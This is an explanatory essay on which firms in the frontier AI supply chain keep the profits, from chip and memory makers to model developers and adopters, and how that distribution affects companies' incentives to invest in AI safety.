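# Who profits from frontier AI, and what that means for safety incentives

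## The AI supply chain and the question of who profits

Frontier AI means the most capable general-purpose AI models available at a given time. Some firms make chips and memory, some run data centres, a few train the models, and a very large number of businesses and public bodies use them. Each firm in this supply chain pays its suppliers, charges its customers, and keeps what is left.

How much profit each firm keeps matters for AI safety, not only for investors, because private companies lead AI development. In *Who Will Make Money on AI?*, a paper for the Washington think tank CNAS, Gertz and Kilcrease (2026) contrast this with nuclear energy, where the US government built weapons first and allowed private power plants a decade later. AI companies are still discovering the risks as they choose what to build and whom to sell it to, and commercial prospects strongly influence those choices.

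### One request, followed back through the chain

Suppose a traveller asks the chat assistant on a travel agency's website whether she can cancel a booking, an example from *Market Incentives for AI Safety Investment* (Tsoy, 2026). The agency is an adopter, meaning a business or public body that uses AI models in its own work or products. It sells holidays to travellers and buys the assistant's answers from someone else.

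An adopter has little choice but to buy a model rather than build one. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) puts the cost of developing a state-of-the-art model at hundreds of millions of dollars in data, computing power and staff. But adopters know their own business. *The Economics of AI Supply Chain Regulation* (2026) describes the same split in healthcare and law, where organisations hold confidential data that general models lack but cannot afford to train a model themselves.

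The agency's software sends the question to a model developer, a company that trains frontier models, such as Anthropic, OpenAI or Google DeepMind. The developer sells access either by the token (a fragment of text, often shorter than a word) or for a flat subscription. In Tsoy's model, a fee per token makes adopters use the model less because each extra answer costs more, while a flat fee doesn't affect how much they use it. Developers also sell to consumers and governments, and use their models internally, for instance to write the code for the next model.

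The developer needs computers to answer the question, and it needed far more of them earlier to train the model. It usually rents them from a cloud provider, a company that owns data centres and sells access to their computing power. The three largest, according to the OECD's *Competition in artificial intelligence infrastructure*, are Amazon Web Services, Microsoft Azure and Google Cloud, and smaller firms such as CoreWeave rent out computing for AI alone. Large cloud providers also often invest billions in a developer, which agrees in return to train and run its models on their machines. They may also sell the developer's models through their own online marketplaces and keep a fee.

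The cloud provider fills its data centres with accelerators, chips that perform many calculations at once. Nvidia, the leading designer of these chips, owns no chip factory and often sells to the cloud provider through other companies. NVIDIA's *Segment Information*, part of its annual filing, lists distributors and the manufacturers of boards and servers among its direct customers.

Nvidia orders its chips from a foundry, a factory that makes chips to other companies' designs. For AI accelerators, that foundry is nearly always TSMC in Taiwan. ASML in the Netherlands supplies TSMC with the machines that print circuit patterns onto silicon, and is the only firm to have brought to market the type that the newest chips require. An accelerator also needs fast memory beside it so that it doesn't sit idle waiting for data. SK Hynix, Samsung and Micron design and make this high-bandwidth memory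 and sell it to chip designers such as Nvidia.

The term "hardware makers" below covers chip designers, foundries, memory makers and equipment makers. *Global giants in the AI supply chain*, a Bank for International Settlements bulletin by Frost, Rishabh and Shreeti (2026), sorts the chain into five layers: computing power, infrastructure, data tools, models and applications. The traveller's question does not pass through the data layer, whose products were used earlier to train the model. Some firms, including Google, work at several layers.

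### Four figures for one firm

News reports on AI companies quote revenue, margins, profits and valuations almost interchangeably. An invented developer shows how far apart these can lie. Here is its year:

| | $ million |
|---|---|
| Revenue | 100 |
| Direct cost of answering requests, mostly rented computing | −40 |
| **Gross profit** | **60** |
| Research and training of new models | −70 |
| Sales, administration and marketplace fees | −15 |
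| **Operating profit** | **−25** |

Revenue is what customers paid. Gross margin is the share of revenue left after subtracting the direct cost of what the firm sold, which is 60 per cent here. Operating profit is revenue minus all running costs, including research and training, before interest, tax and changes in the value of financial instruments. This firm earns a good margin on the answers it sells but still loses $25 million, because it spends more on its next model than it makes on the current one.

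The first two figures also depend on accounting choices. Suppose the firm spends $10 million of its computing on free users. If it counts that sum as marketing instead of a direct cost, its gross margin rises to 70 per cent, while its revenue and loss stay the same. Or suppose customers paid $20 million of the $100 million through a cloud provider's marketplace, which kept $4 million. The firm can report $100 million in revenue and count the fee as an expense, or report only the $96 million it received. The loss is $25 million either way. Peterson (2026), in *Is the business of frontier AI companies selling tokens?*, notes that developers reportedly differ in how they record such sales and that outsiders lack the information to make their figures comparable.

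Growth can also make a firm's annualised revenue higher than its actual sales for the year. If monthly sales climbed from about $4 million in January to $15 million in December, the firm can truthfully announce an annualised "run rate" of $180 million, twelve times its December sales, even though it sold $100 million that year.

A firm's valuation is, in principle, the sum of all the cash it will ever generate, with later cash counting for less. Imagine that investors expect no cash from the invented developer for ten years and then $400 million a year for ever. That forecast is worth about $660 million today if they demand a return of 15 per cent a year, and about $1.54 billion if they demand 10 per cent. The same forecast for a loss-making firm can therefore support one valuation more than twice as high as another. In Peterson's main calculation for two large developers, roughly three quarters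 of the value comes from cash generated after the tenth year.

The headline valuation from a funding round is even less reliable. New investors often get shares with special protections, so multiplying the price they paid per share by the total number of shares can overstate what the company is worth. Some of those investors also sell computing to the developer and may profit from that even if the shares perform poorly.

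### Creating value and keeping it

None of these figures measures how useful the technology is. Value creation is the total benefit a technology brings, and value capture is the part of it a given firm keeps as profit. Suppose the travel agency would have spent $5 on staff time to answer the traveller's question, and the model answers it equally well for 10 cents. The developer spends 4 cents of that on computing and has 6 cents left to put towards research and its other costs. The agency saves $4.90, so it gets almost all the benefit.

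Economists call the agency's $4.90 consumer surplus, the difference between what a buyer would have been willing to pay and what it paid. The buyer here is a business and may not keep the gain. If rival agencies install similar assistants, they will compete on price, and some of the $4.90 will go to travellers as cheaper holidays.

Economists use "rent" to mean profit above what is needed to keep a firm supplying its product. A firm can earn rent because rivals cannot easily copy or replace what it sells. For example, if a memory maker would keep producing a part at $10 but gets $25 because other firms cannot make enough of them, it earns a rent of $15 on each part.

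An externality is a cost or benefit that falls on people outside a transaction and so isn't reflected in its price. If the assistant misstates the cancellation terms, the agency has a reason to care because it faces an angry customer. But if somebody uses the same model to make fake intimate images of a stranger, an example in the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, the harm falls on a victim who had no part in the sale.

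### The hypothesis and its rival

A popular hypothesis, recently put forward by Garicano and Saa-Requejo in *Three theses on AI value capture*, is that the returns from general AI capability go to the suppliers of scarce inputs and the firms that use the models, while developers compete their profits away. A developer's customers can switch to a rival by changing a software setting, and they keep the data they use to adapt a model. Open-weight models, whose parameters anyone can download, run and modify, limit what the leading developers can charge. According to an old economic theory, firms that sell the same product and can cut prices freely undercut one another until the price falls to the cost of producing one more unit. The developers' suppliers face no such pressure, since few companies can make advanced chips or memory and long contracts tie up their capacity. Adopters are held back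 by a lack of redesigned workflows, usable data and managers with the authority to overrule resistance, and rarely by a lack of intelligence. Those that have these complementary assets, which a firm needs to turn an invention into income, keep the gains whichever model they use.

On the opposing view, developers keep a large and growing share. In *AI Value Capture*, written for the research firm SemiAnalysis, Nishball, Patel and Cheang (2026) accept that the profits went to infrastructure from 2023 to 2025. They argue that AI agents, models that carry out long tasks on their own, ended that period. When a few dollars of tokens replace days of skilled work, customers want the best model rather than the cheapest, so open-weight models do little to hold down prices. Computing power is also too scarce for any developer to serve the whole market, and one that undercut its rivals could not handle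 the customers it won. Prices can then follow the value of the work. In *Up the Stack*, Narayanan and Kapur argue that developers can also make lasting profits without relying on scarcity, by moving from selling bare access to selling products and agents that become part of a customer's daily operations and are hard to replace. Peterson points to other possible sources of income, such as royalties on drugs that a model helps to discover, or stakes in the businesses that use it.

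The two sides disagree mostly about how long present conditions will last. Nishball and colleagues see no meaningful relief in the supply of chips and memory. Narayanan and Kapur expect the shortage to pass, and think the price of plain model access will then fall towards its cost. They therefore agree with the hypothesis about model access but disagree with it about the developers' overall prospects. Garicano and Saa-Requejo concede that in coding, a developer might learn enough from heavy use to stay ahead. A few profitable quarters during a shortage are consistent with both views, so they settle little. Margins that survived a glut of computing power would be much harder to reconcile with the hypothesis.

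### What a safety incentive is

A safety investment is money or computing power that a firm spends, or a delay it accepts, to make a model less likely to cause harm. The firm's safety incentive is the private gain it expects from that investment minus the cost. The gain might come from higher prices, retained customers or avoided lawsuits. Society's gain is everyone's benefits minus the cost, and it can be very different from the firm's.

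Part of the gap opens up inside the supply chain. Tsoy writes the two sides' profits roughly as follows:

- Developer's profit = access fees − cost of running the model − developer's safety investment
- Adopter's profit = sales − production costs − cost of safety accidents − access fee − adopter's safety investment

In the economic model, only the adopter's payoff includes the cost of accidents. A developer gains from making its AI safer only if adopters pay more for it, and it has to spend the money before bargaining over the fee.

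In a hypothetical case, a safeguard would cost the developer $30 million, save adopters $50 million in accidents, and spare outsiders another $40 million of harm. If bargaining splits the adopters' saving evenly, the developer collects $25 million. Its safety incentive is therefore minus $5 million, and it doesn't build the safeguard. Building it would have made society $60 million better off. The developer and adopters together would have gained $20 million of that, so the developer's choice is wrong for its own industry even if harm to outsiders is ignored.

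Tsoy also concludes, in general form, that the developer may underinvest because it does not receive the full surplus its investment creates. Competing adopters, by contrast, tend to spend more on safety than would maximise the industry's joint profit, plausibly because fewer accidents lower a firm's costs and help it take sales from rivals. The model covers everyday failures such as toxic language or unqualified advice, and Tsoy explicitly excludes catastrophic risks.

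The private incentive to prevent harm to outsiders is weaker still. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* observes that firms have less reason to prevent harms that are diffuse, delayed or hard to trace, and that it remains unclear how far existing liability law covers harm from AI. A developer that holds a model back for more testing also risks losing customers to a less cautious competitor, and that lost business is part of the cost of safety, as are engineers' salaries.

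Profits can affect safety by four routes:

- Release choices: expected income influences whether a developer sells access to a model, publishes its weights, restricts it to chosen customers or keeps it for internal use, where outsiders see least of it.
- Appetite for risk: thin margins may tempt a developer to cut corners to survive, while fat ones may pay for caution or simply make the race more worth winning.
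- Payment for safer models: businesses and governments bear more of the cost when a model fails than consumers do, so Gertz and Kilcrease expect them to demand more safety from the developers that sell to them.
- The reach of policy: export controls, liability rules, procurement and competition law each act on different firms, so their force depends on where in the chain the money and the bargaining power lie.

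## What decides how much an inventor keeps

David Teece, an economist at the University of California, Berkeley, set out the standard account of who profits from an invention in a 1986 article. *Capturing Value From Technological Innovation*, a revised version of that article, begins with inventors who lost out. Royal Crown sold the first diet cola and the first cola in a can, but Coca-Cola and Pepsi followed almost at once. Bowmar introduced the pocket calculator and went out of business.

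In Teece's account, the profit from an invention can go to the inventor, to imitators, or to firms that own complementary assets, which are other things the product needs. Who gets it depends on how easily others can copy the invention, whether the industry has settled on a standard design, and who owns those assets.

### Copying, design and complementary assets

The law and the nature of the knowledge determine how hard an invention is to copy. Patents protect new chemicals fairly well, but competitors can design around many other patents at modest cost. Secrecy works only if a firm can sell its product without revealing how it makes it. Teece's example of strong protection is the formula for Coca-Cola syrup. His example at the other extreme is the simplex algorithm, a mathematical procedure for finding the best plan under a set of constraints, which anybody who has read the description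 can use.

An inventor with strong protection against copying is almost sure to earn money for a while. It has time to fix a bad first design and to buy, build or hire whatever else it needs. Teece thinks such protection is the exception, so most of his argument is about inventions that others can copy.

A frontier model is only partly protected from imitation. The developer can keep the parameters secret on its own servers, much as Coca-Cola keeps its formula, but a competitor doesn't need them if it can train a comparable model by its own methods.

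How much an inventor keeps also depends on timing. Firms in a young industry sell very different products until, after some trial and error, one design wins, as the Model T did in cars and the DC-3 in aircraft. Firms then compete on price, and large-scale production starts to matter. If copying is easy, an imitator can modify the inventor's product while designs are still changing, and the modified version may become the standard. De Havilland's Comet, the first jet airliner, entered service in 1952, six years before Boeing's 707, but De Havilland had committed to a flawed design and couldn't convert to Boeing's when that one won. Expensive prototypes increase this risk because a firm that can afford only one or two attempts is less likely to find the winning design.

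Once firms compete on price, complementary assets become decisive. Some are generic. A factory can make a new running shoe largely with ordinary equipment, and an inventor can hire one on ordinary terms. Others are specialised. Mazda's rotary engine needed specially equipped repair shops, and those shops were of little use without the engine. Few firms will own such an asset, and a firm that builds one can't recover its money if the product fails. Teece concludes that if anyone can copy the invention and one firm has a complete monopoly over an asset that every seller needs, all the profit could go to that firm.

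An inventor can try to own the asset or secure it by contract. Ownership takes cash and time, and a partner under contract may learn how to compete. Getting a partner to commit can also be costly. Canon helped develop Apple's LaserWriter printer only after Apple agreed to buy a certain number of copier engines, which left Apple with much of the financial risk.

Peterson applies this reasoning to OpenAI and Anthropic. A developer whose model helps discover a drug might earn only its access fees, while firms that control manufacturing or distribution take part of the profit.

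The right assets can also make up for ordinary technology. IBM built its 1981 personal computer mostly from standard parts, but it had a trusted name, a reputation for service and access to shops. It also published the technical details, and by mid-1983 there were at least 3,000 hardware and software products for the machine. Publishing the details also helped other firms build compatible computers. Teece, writing a few years later, thought these clones had only somewhat slowed IBM's growth. But the lasting profits went to Microsoft, which supplied the operating system, and Intel, which supplied the processor, and IBM eventually sold the business. So the framework is better at explaining where profits went than at forecasting which asset will be scarce in ten years.

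### EMI and the CT scanner

Teece's main example of an inventor that lost is EMI, a British music and electronics company. Its engineer Godfrey Hounsfield invented the CT scanner, which takes X-ray readings from many angles and uses a computer to calculate a cross-section of the body. *How CT happened* (Schulz, Stein and Pelc, 2021) recounts that it took about three years and £69,000 to get from his proposal to the first scan of a live patient in October 1971. One early estimate put the world market at 12 machines, but EMI delivered about 1,000. *Playing leap-frog with Elephants* (Mitchell, 1989) describes EMI's medical electronics business as "wildly successful" by 1977, but the company sold the business in April 1980.

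Once the scanner was on the market, competitors could easily copy its essential features by taking it apart, and courts upheld some of EMI's patent claims only later. About 20 companies, including EMI, sold scanners in the first decade.

The scanner's design was still changing too. EMI's early machines moved the X-ray tube and detectors across the patient in a straight line, turned them slightly, and repeated. According to *Development of the EMI 7070 and Beyond*, an account of the company's later scanners, EMI still had the largest market share in 1976 with a machine of this kind that took 18 seconds per scan. General Electric's scanner rotated the tube and detectors continuously and could finish a scan in about five seconds. GE's early images had ring-shaped errors that many in the field thought nobody would ever eliminate, and EMI chose a more complicated design to avoid them. GE then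 solved the problem, and EMI sold only 43 of its new machines before it left the business.

EMI also lacked the complementary assets. Hospitals needed a lot of training and servicing to run such an advanced machine, and many preferred to buy from suppliers they already knew. GE and another American firm, Technicare, had the staff and the reputation. Prospect's *Scanner in the works* (2004) adds that EMI set up its own manufacturing in the United States instead of looking for a strong local partner, and that for some time its medical side had no full-time head. Then the US government, worried about health costs, restricted hospitals' purchases of scanners. This hurt every manufacturer, because the United States accounted for two-thirds of world sales.

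EMI still made money from its CT patents. It merged with Thorn Electrical Industries in 1979, and the new company kept the patents and eventually licensed them to all CT manufacturers. Schulz and colleagues put the income at "many tens of millions of pounds". Technicare had ties to hospitals, but these were not enough to save it. It overtook EMI in 1978 but soon fell behind GE, lost money on its expensive later scanners, and became part of GE in 1986.

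Garicano and Saa-Requejo treat EMI as a warning to AI developers because, they argue, it had to spend all its scanner revenue on staying ahead. That can be only part of the explanation for EMI's failure. Schulz and colleagues blame a rapidly changing market, product delays and changes of management, while Teece stresses EMI's lack of training and service.

Hospitals benefited greatly from the competition. Trajtenberg (1990), in *Product Innovations, Price Indices and the (Mis)Measurement of Economic Performance*, estimated that the real price of CT scanners, adjusted for performance, fell by an average of 55 per cent a year over the first decade. At that rate, the same performance costs less than a tenth of its original price after three years. An index that doesn't adjust for performance misses most of this benefit and shows a substantial price increase over the same period.

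### Nordhaus's 2 per cent

William Nordhaus, an economist at Yale, estimated in *Schumpeterian Profits in the American Economy* (2004) that innovators keep, on average, about 2.2 per cent of the total value of their innovations. His data covered American businesses outside farming from 1948 to 2001.

Nordhaus based his estimate on how productivity gains divide between profits and prices, rather than adding up the returns on individual inventions. If innovators kept the whole gain from a cost-cutting method, prices would stay the same and profits would rise by the full saving. If they kept none of it, prices would fall as much as costs. He estimated from the actual pattern that innovators at first capture about 7 per cent of the gain. He also judged that this extra profit shrinks by about 20 per cent a year as competitors catch up, while the benefit to society lasts.

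A simplified example shows how an innovator who keeps 7 per cent of the savings in the first year can end up with only about 2 per cent overall. Suppose an innovation saves society $100 a year for ever. The innovator earns $7 in the first year, and that profit falls by 20 per cent each year. At a discount rate of 10 per cent a year, the savings are worth $1,000 today and the innovator's profits about $23, or 2.3 per cent of the savings.

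In *Schumpeterian Profits and the Alchemist Fallacy* (2005), Nordhaus added estimates for major industries and again concluded that innovators receive a tiny fraction of the social return.

The exact figure is uncertain. If profits in the example shrank by 5 per cent a year instead of 20, the innovator's share would double to 4.7 per cent. Productivity also rises for reasons that no firm could charge for, such as publicly funded research, and a firm may pay part of its gain to talented employees as salaries, which do not count as profit. The data end in 2001, before the most profitable years of the large internet companies.

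Even a perfectly measured average cannot show how much a particular AI developer will keep. The average would be 2 per cent if every innovator kept 2 per cent, but also if one in fifty kept everything and the rest got nothing, provided their innovations were equally valuable. A small share can also be a lot of money, since 2 per cent of $5 trillion a year is $100 billion. Nordhaus's estimate is a good reason to doubt that a valuable technology must make its inventor rich. To say more about a particular developer, one has to look at what its customers would do without it.

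### The price ceiling

Suppose a frontier model is worth V to a buyer and costs p. The buyer gains V − p. The next best model is worth V′ and costs p′, so it would bring a gain of V′ − p′. As long as that alternative is worth having at all, the buyer chooses the frontier model only if

V − p ≥ V′ − p′

which rearranges to

p ≤ p′ + (V − V′).

The developer can therefore charge no more than the price of the next best model plus the extra value its own model provides. The table shows this calculation for one task, in dollars, assuming the developer charges the maximum. "Developer keeps" means the price minus computing costs, before subtracting research and other costs.

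| | Small gap | Large gap | Small gap, scarce computing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Value of frontier model (V) | 10.00 | 10.00 | 10.00 |
| Value of next best model (V′) | 9.00 | 4.00 | 9.00 |
| Price of next best model (p′) | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| **Price ceiling** | **1.50** | **6.50** | **1.50** |
| Cost of computing | 0.80 | 0.80 | 1.40 |
| **Developer keeps** | **0.70** | **5.70** | **0.10** |
| **Buyer keeps** | **8.50** | **3.50** | **8.50** |

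The frontier model is worth $10 in every column, but the developer keeps between 10 cents and $5.70. The amount depends on the developer's lead over the next best model and on how scarce its inputs are. Total value matters only to the extent that it widens that lead. If the frontier model were worth $100 and the next best $99, the developer in the first column would still keep 70 cents, and the buyer would keep $98.50.

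The last column somewhat understates what the developer would keep, because it leaves the price of the alternative at 50 cents during a shortage of computing, even though the rival needs computers too. If the rival's price rose in the same proportion as the developer's computing cost, to about 88 cents, the ceiling would rise to $1.88 and the developer would keep 48 cents. A shortage hurts a developer most when the alternative is a small model that needs little computing.

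The next best model may also come from another frontier developer. If the two models are equally good, V − V′ is zero. If there is also computing power to spare, competition would push the price down to 80 cents and leave both developers with nothing.

A frontier model can sell for much more than its cheap competitors. Garicano and Saa-Requejo compare MiniMax M2.5, a Chinese open-weight model priced at $1.15 per million output tokens, with Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 at $25. They are right that the cheap model limits the price of the expensive one. If a buyer would need the same number of tokens from either model, the limit is $1.15 plus whatever extra the buyer thinks Opus is worth. A buyer in that position who knowingly pays $25 must think Opus is worth at least $23.85 more per million tokens. The list prices don't show how many buyers think so, or how many would leave if Anthropic charged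 $30.

Buyers differ in how much they gain from the better model, and a developer with a single price can't charge each of them the most it would pay. With one customer from the first column and one from the second, a price of $6.50 attracts only the second and leaves the developer $5.70 after computing costs. A price of $1.50 attracts both but leaves only $1.40. With ten customers from the first column and one from the second, the lower price leaves the developer more, $7.70, even though the customer who would have paid $6.50 pays only $1.50. This gives the developer a reason to offer several models at different prices.

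### Bargaining power

Large customers often negotiate instead of accepting a list price, in which case the developer may get less than the full ceiling. Each side's bargaining power is the share it gets of the joint gain, which is what the two sides together make from a deal beyond what they could make without one.

In the first column of the table, a deal creates $9.20 of value, which is the $10 benefit minus 80 cents of computing. The buyer could get $8.50 from the next best model anyway. Only 70 cents is therefore at stake between them. If they have equal bargaining power, each takes 35 cents and the price is $1.15. In the second column the joint gain is $5.70, and an even split gives a price of $3.65. In general:

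price = computing cost + developer's share × (price ceiling − computing cost)

A side usually gets a larger share if it can wait or if it can decide on behalf of many buyers. Teece notes that a government can sometimes force a foreign innovator to accept worse terms by acting as a single buyer or by blocking the innovator's access to local assets.

The developer bargains with its own suppliers in the same way. If only one cloud provider has spare capacity, the developer cannot serve the customer without it, so the provider can bargain for a share of the 35 cents the developer won from the customer.

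### Inventions that users have to finish

So far V has been a fixed number. For some technologies, V depends on what the buyers do, and bargaining power can then change how much value there is to share.

*General Purpose Technologies "Engines of Growth?"* (Bresnahan and Trajtenberg, working paper 1992, journal article 1995) analyses general-purpose technologies, which spread through many industries, keep improving, and make their users' own inventive work more productive. Steam engines, electric motors and semiconductors are the usual examples. Factories gained fairly little from replacing a steam engine with one large electric motor. They gained more when engineers gave each machine its own motor and rearranged the building around the flow of work, which the makers of motors could not do for them.

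Suppose a hospital could spend $4 million redesigning its record-keeping around an AI model and save $10 million. This example ignores computing costs and assumes that the savings depend on one particular model. If the developer can later raise its price enough to take half the savings, the hospital keeps $5 million, or $1 million more than it spent on the redesign. If the developer can take 70 per cent, the hospital keeps only $3 million and loses money. A hospital that expects this won't start, and the developer gets nothing. Being able to switch models keeps the developer's price down, which also makes it safer for the hospital to invest.

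Developers also have too little reason to improve their models, because they collect only part of what users gain. A better model makes redesign more worthwhile for thousands of users. Each user that reorganises its work adds to demand, which helps fund better models that benefit all the others, but users don't take this into account when deciding whether to invest. Bresnahan and Trajtenberg conclude that ordinary market dealings can therefore produce too little innovation, too late, among both the suppliers of the technology and its users.

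A binding promise about future prices can help. If the developer commits in advance to charging the hospital $4 million in total, the hospital comes out $2 million ahead and goes through with the redesign. The developer earns $4 million, whereas it would have earned nothing if it had remained free to demand $7 million.

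## Why chips, memory and cloud capacity earn high profits

Hardware makers face the same kind of price ceiling as developers. Theirs was high in 2026 because the alternatives were usually much slower or already sold.

Nvidia's revenue was $115.8 billion in the three months to 25 October 2026, about double the figure a year earlier, and its net income was $65.3 billion. Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia's revenue hits $115.8 billion as Vera Rubin generates $20 billion* (2026) puts Nvidia's gross margin at 74.8 per cent. The company expects a margin of 71 to 72 per cent in the following quarter.

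The table compares operating margins, which also subtract research and overheads. The Nvidia row is calculated from the company's forecast of about $130 billion in revenue and $11 billion in operating expenses. The other rows cover July to September 2026 and use figures from SK Hynix (2026), Amazon (2026), The Tribune's *TSMC Q3 (July- Sep) profit jumps 68.7% to USD 23.9 billion* (2026) and Asianet Newsable's *GOOGL Stock Slumps 11% After-Hours* (2026).

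| | Revenue, $ billion | Operating margin | A year earlier |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nvidia (forecast, quarter to January 2027) | 130 | about 63% | – |
| SK Hynix | 78 | 80% | 47% |
| TSMC | 46.7 | 59% | 51% |
| Amazon Web Services | 46.0 | 39% | 35% |
| Google Cloud | 30.7 | 36% | 24% |

Revenue at Microsoft's Azure rose 48 per cent to $33.2 billion, according to CNA's *Microsoft's cloud growth, cash flow offer respite from AI spending fears*, but Microsoft doesn't publish Azure's profit separately. All three cloud businesses also sell ordinary storage and databases, so their margins reflect more than AI.

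SK Hynix earned an operating profit of about $62 billion, more than twice TSMC's $27 billion, even though it has two large competitors in memory and TSMC makes nearly all the leading AI chips. A hardware maker's profit evidently depends on more than how hard the company is to replace.

### Where the rents come from

Nvidia sells software and complete systems along with its chips, and both add to its lead. In a benchmark that Nishball and colleagues describe, one Nvidia chip produced about 1,000 tokens a second without three software optimisations and about 14,000 with them. A rival chip with equally good circuits but worse software would therefore be a much worse product. Nvidia's GB300 system, which links 72 processors in one rack, produces up to 17 times as many tokens per processor as the older H100, while each processor costs only about 70 per cent more to own and run. This can cut the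 hardware cost of a token to about a tenth, so buyers gain from upgrading even at Nvidia's prices.

TSMC's rent comes from its factories. Capacity is tightest in a manufacturing process called N3, which current AI chips from Nvidia, AMD, Google and Amazon all need. AI chips took 9 per cent of N3 output in 2025, and Garicano and Saa-Requejo cite forecasts that this share will reach 60 per cent in 2026 and 90 per cent in 2027.

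SK Hynix, one of the three main makers of high-bandwidth memory, has almost half of that market and says demand is twice what it can deliver, according to Mediafax's *Cererea pentru cipurile AI este de două ori mai mare decât oferta* (2026). New memory factories take years to build, and the most advanced production processes are hard to master.

Long contracts also keep newcomers from getting existing capacity. Nvidia's commitments to buy components and manufacturing capacity rose from $119 billion at the end of April 2026 to $390 billion by late October, including $203 billion for the financial year that ends in January 2028. Nvidia attributes the latest increase mainly to memory. SK Hynix has signed agreements with 14 large customers, typically for five years, that cover more than half its output in 2027 and 2028. Korea JoongAng Daily's *SK hynix says DRAM, HBM booked through 2029* (2026)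 reports that the company told investors its main memory products are effectively sold out through 2029, counting orders still under discussion. A start-up with an excellent chip design would still have to find a factory and memory, and it could not offer suppliers the prepayments that Nvidia can.

### Market power or shortage

A firm can earn a rent because rivals cannot match its product, or because the whole industry is short of capacity. The memory maker in the earlier example sold a part for $25 that it would have kept producing at $10, so its rent was $15. If rivals open new factories and the price falls to $11, most of that rent came from a shortage. If rivals have spare capacity and customers still pay $25, the rent comes from market power. Economists sometimes call the temporary rent from a shortage a quasi-rent. It can be very large, but high prices fund new factories, which eventually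 end the shortage.

Most of SK Hynix's recent gain looks temporary in this sense. Its quarterly revenue rose by about 80 trillion won in a year, while its operating costs rose by only about 8 trillion. Higher prices and a shift towards more expensive products must account for most of the difference. Between the second and third quarters, the average price of its DRAM, the main type of computer memory, rose by more than 25 per cent, while shipments rose by about 10 per cent. Samsung, its largest rival, forecast an operating profit more than eight times that of a year earlier, according to The Straits Times' *Taiwan chip giant TSMC says net profit hit record in third quarter* (2026). A superior product is unlikely to explain SK Hynix's gain when its main competitor's profit is also rising sharply.

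Still, the three firms each know how the last glut ended, so they may add capacity cautiously, which would prolong the shortage. SK Hynix expects it to last through 2030. Its contracts also keep prices within an agreed range, so some of the excess profit could continue after the shortage ends.

Nvidia's profits depend less on this year's shortage. Its net income was about 56 per cent of revenue both in the latest quarter and a year earlier, when the rent for an H100, one of its older chips, was near its lowest point. Its newest chips may have been scarce even then, so we don't yet know what Nvidia would earn if they were plentiful. Stratechery's *TSMC Risk* quotes large technology companies that wanted more computing than they had, and TSMC's chief executive, C.C. Wei, who blamed the shortfall on a lack of chips rather than electricity.

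### Why Nvidia and TSMC charge less than they could

A seller that can't meet demand normally raises its price until some buyers drop out. Memory makers did roughly that, and by May 2026 memory prices had risen sixfold in a year. Nvidia and TSMC mostly kept their prices steady and let customers wait.

Nishball and colleagues estimate how much more Nvidia could have charged for its newest system, Vera Rubin. Their figures imply that each Rubin processor provides 17.5 petaFLOPs of computing power, where one petaFLOP is a quadrillion calculations per second. Renters were paying about $0.70 an hour per petaFLOP on the previous system, and at that rate a Rubin processor would rent for 17.5 × $0.70 = $12.25 an hour. A cloud provider that buys the system at Nvidia's price needs to charge $4.92 an hour per processor to earn its usual return of 15.6 per cent a year.

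| Hourly rent per processor | Per petaFLOP | What happens at this rent |
|---|---|---|
| $4.92 | $0.28 | Cloud provider earns its usual 15.6% a year |
| $8.00 | $0.46 | Cloud provider earns 38% a year |
| $9.63 | $0.55 | Computing gets cheaper at about its past rate |
| $12.25 | $0.70 | Renter does no better than with the older system |

At the lowest rent, $4.92, the renter, which may be a model developer, keeps the whole $7.33 difference between the lowest and highest rents. At $8.00, the cloud provider gets $3.08 of it and the renter keeps $4.25. Nvidia could take some of the difference by charging more for the system, and Nishball and colleagues think a price increase of about 40 per cent would still leave both the cloud provider and the renter better off. Their highest rent, $12.25, is probably too high for the long run, because rents on the older system should fall once Rubin processors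 are common.

TSMC charges less for wafers than it could, which helps chip designers keep high margins of their own. The weaker designers benefit most. Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, said in 2024 that TSMC should charge more, and Nishball and colleagues think he meant it, since Nvidia could afford higher prices that would shut out competitors. By keeping prices down, TSMC keeps more customers in business and depends less on Nvidia.

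Garicano and Saa-Requejo explain the low prices as an investment in market growth, with the two companies maximising use now to collect revenue later. But a lower price can't put more chips into use when every chip sells anyway. It could still raise later revenue indirectly, by leaving customers with money to build data centres around Nvidia's technology and less reason to design their own chips.

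Fear of competition authorities is another possible reason. Nvidia already faces scrutiny, and a jump in its margins would attract more. Its pricing of other products fits this explanation fairly well. Nvidia charges most customers similar prices for processors, but a small cloud provider may pay twice as much as a large one for the same network switch. Nishball and colleagues also expect Nvidia to earn more on memory, which they don't consider an antitrust concern. But large cloud providers have the engineers to buy and assemble cheaper networks themselves, so the difference in switch prices could reflect their bargaining power.

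Nishball and colleagues also suspect that Nvidia and TSMC set prices too low by mistake. They think Nvidia still assumed that customers would pay less each year for the same amount of computing, even though AI agents had made it more valuable, and they call TSMC's low prices a "strategic error". Later events make a mistake by TSMC hard to believe. Wei said in June that he would like to raise prices but would avoid abrupt increases like those of some memory firms. The company then planned rises of 5 to 10 per cent from 2027 to cover higher costs, according to CNA's *TSMC to raise chipmaking prices by up to 10% in 2027*, and a spokesperson called its pricing "strategic, not opportunistic". The Next Web's *TSMC does not rule out price rises* reports that it had also considered charging 15 per cent more for N3 wafers in late 2026. TSMC knows it could charge more, but it has long accepted smaller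 gains in good years in return for steadier profits in bad ones.

Nvidia also has a more ordinary reason. Colette Kress, its interim chief executive, told investors that it had absorbed higher costs to honour existing orders. New prices will apply in the next financial year, but Nvidia expects them to bring its gross margin back only to 72 or 73 per cent, below its October level. So it seems to be passing on its costs and not yet trying to charge what the computing is worth. But Nvidia does share in high rents through $32 billion of agreements with smaller cloud providers, which buy its hardware and also give it part of their rental income above a guaranteed minimum.

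### Dearer memory and custom chips

High memory prices move profit from other hardware makers to memory makers, and they are one reason Nvidia's margin is expected to fall. They also raise cloud providers' costs. Amazon increased its planned 2026 capital spending from $200 billion to $220 billion, mainly because of memory prices, according to Boston 25 News' *Amazon delivers disappointing 3Q results and offers cautious outlook for holiday period*.

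Nvidia's largest customers are designing their own chips to replace Nvidia's. Google has its Tensor Processing Units, or TPUs, and Amazon has Trainium. The savings can be large. Suppose a cloud provider needs chips that Nvidia would sell for $100 million and that cost Nvidia $25 million to make. If the provider can get equally capable chips made for $35 million, it saves $65 million, minus what it pays its own designers and programmers. Only a firm that needs a huge number of chips can save enough to justify those design costs.

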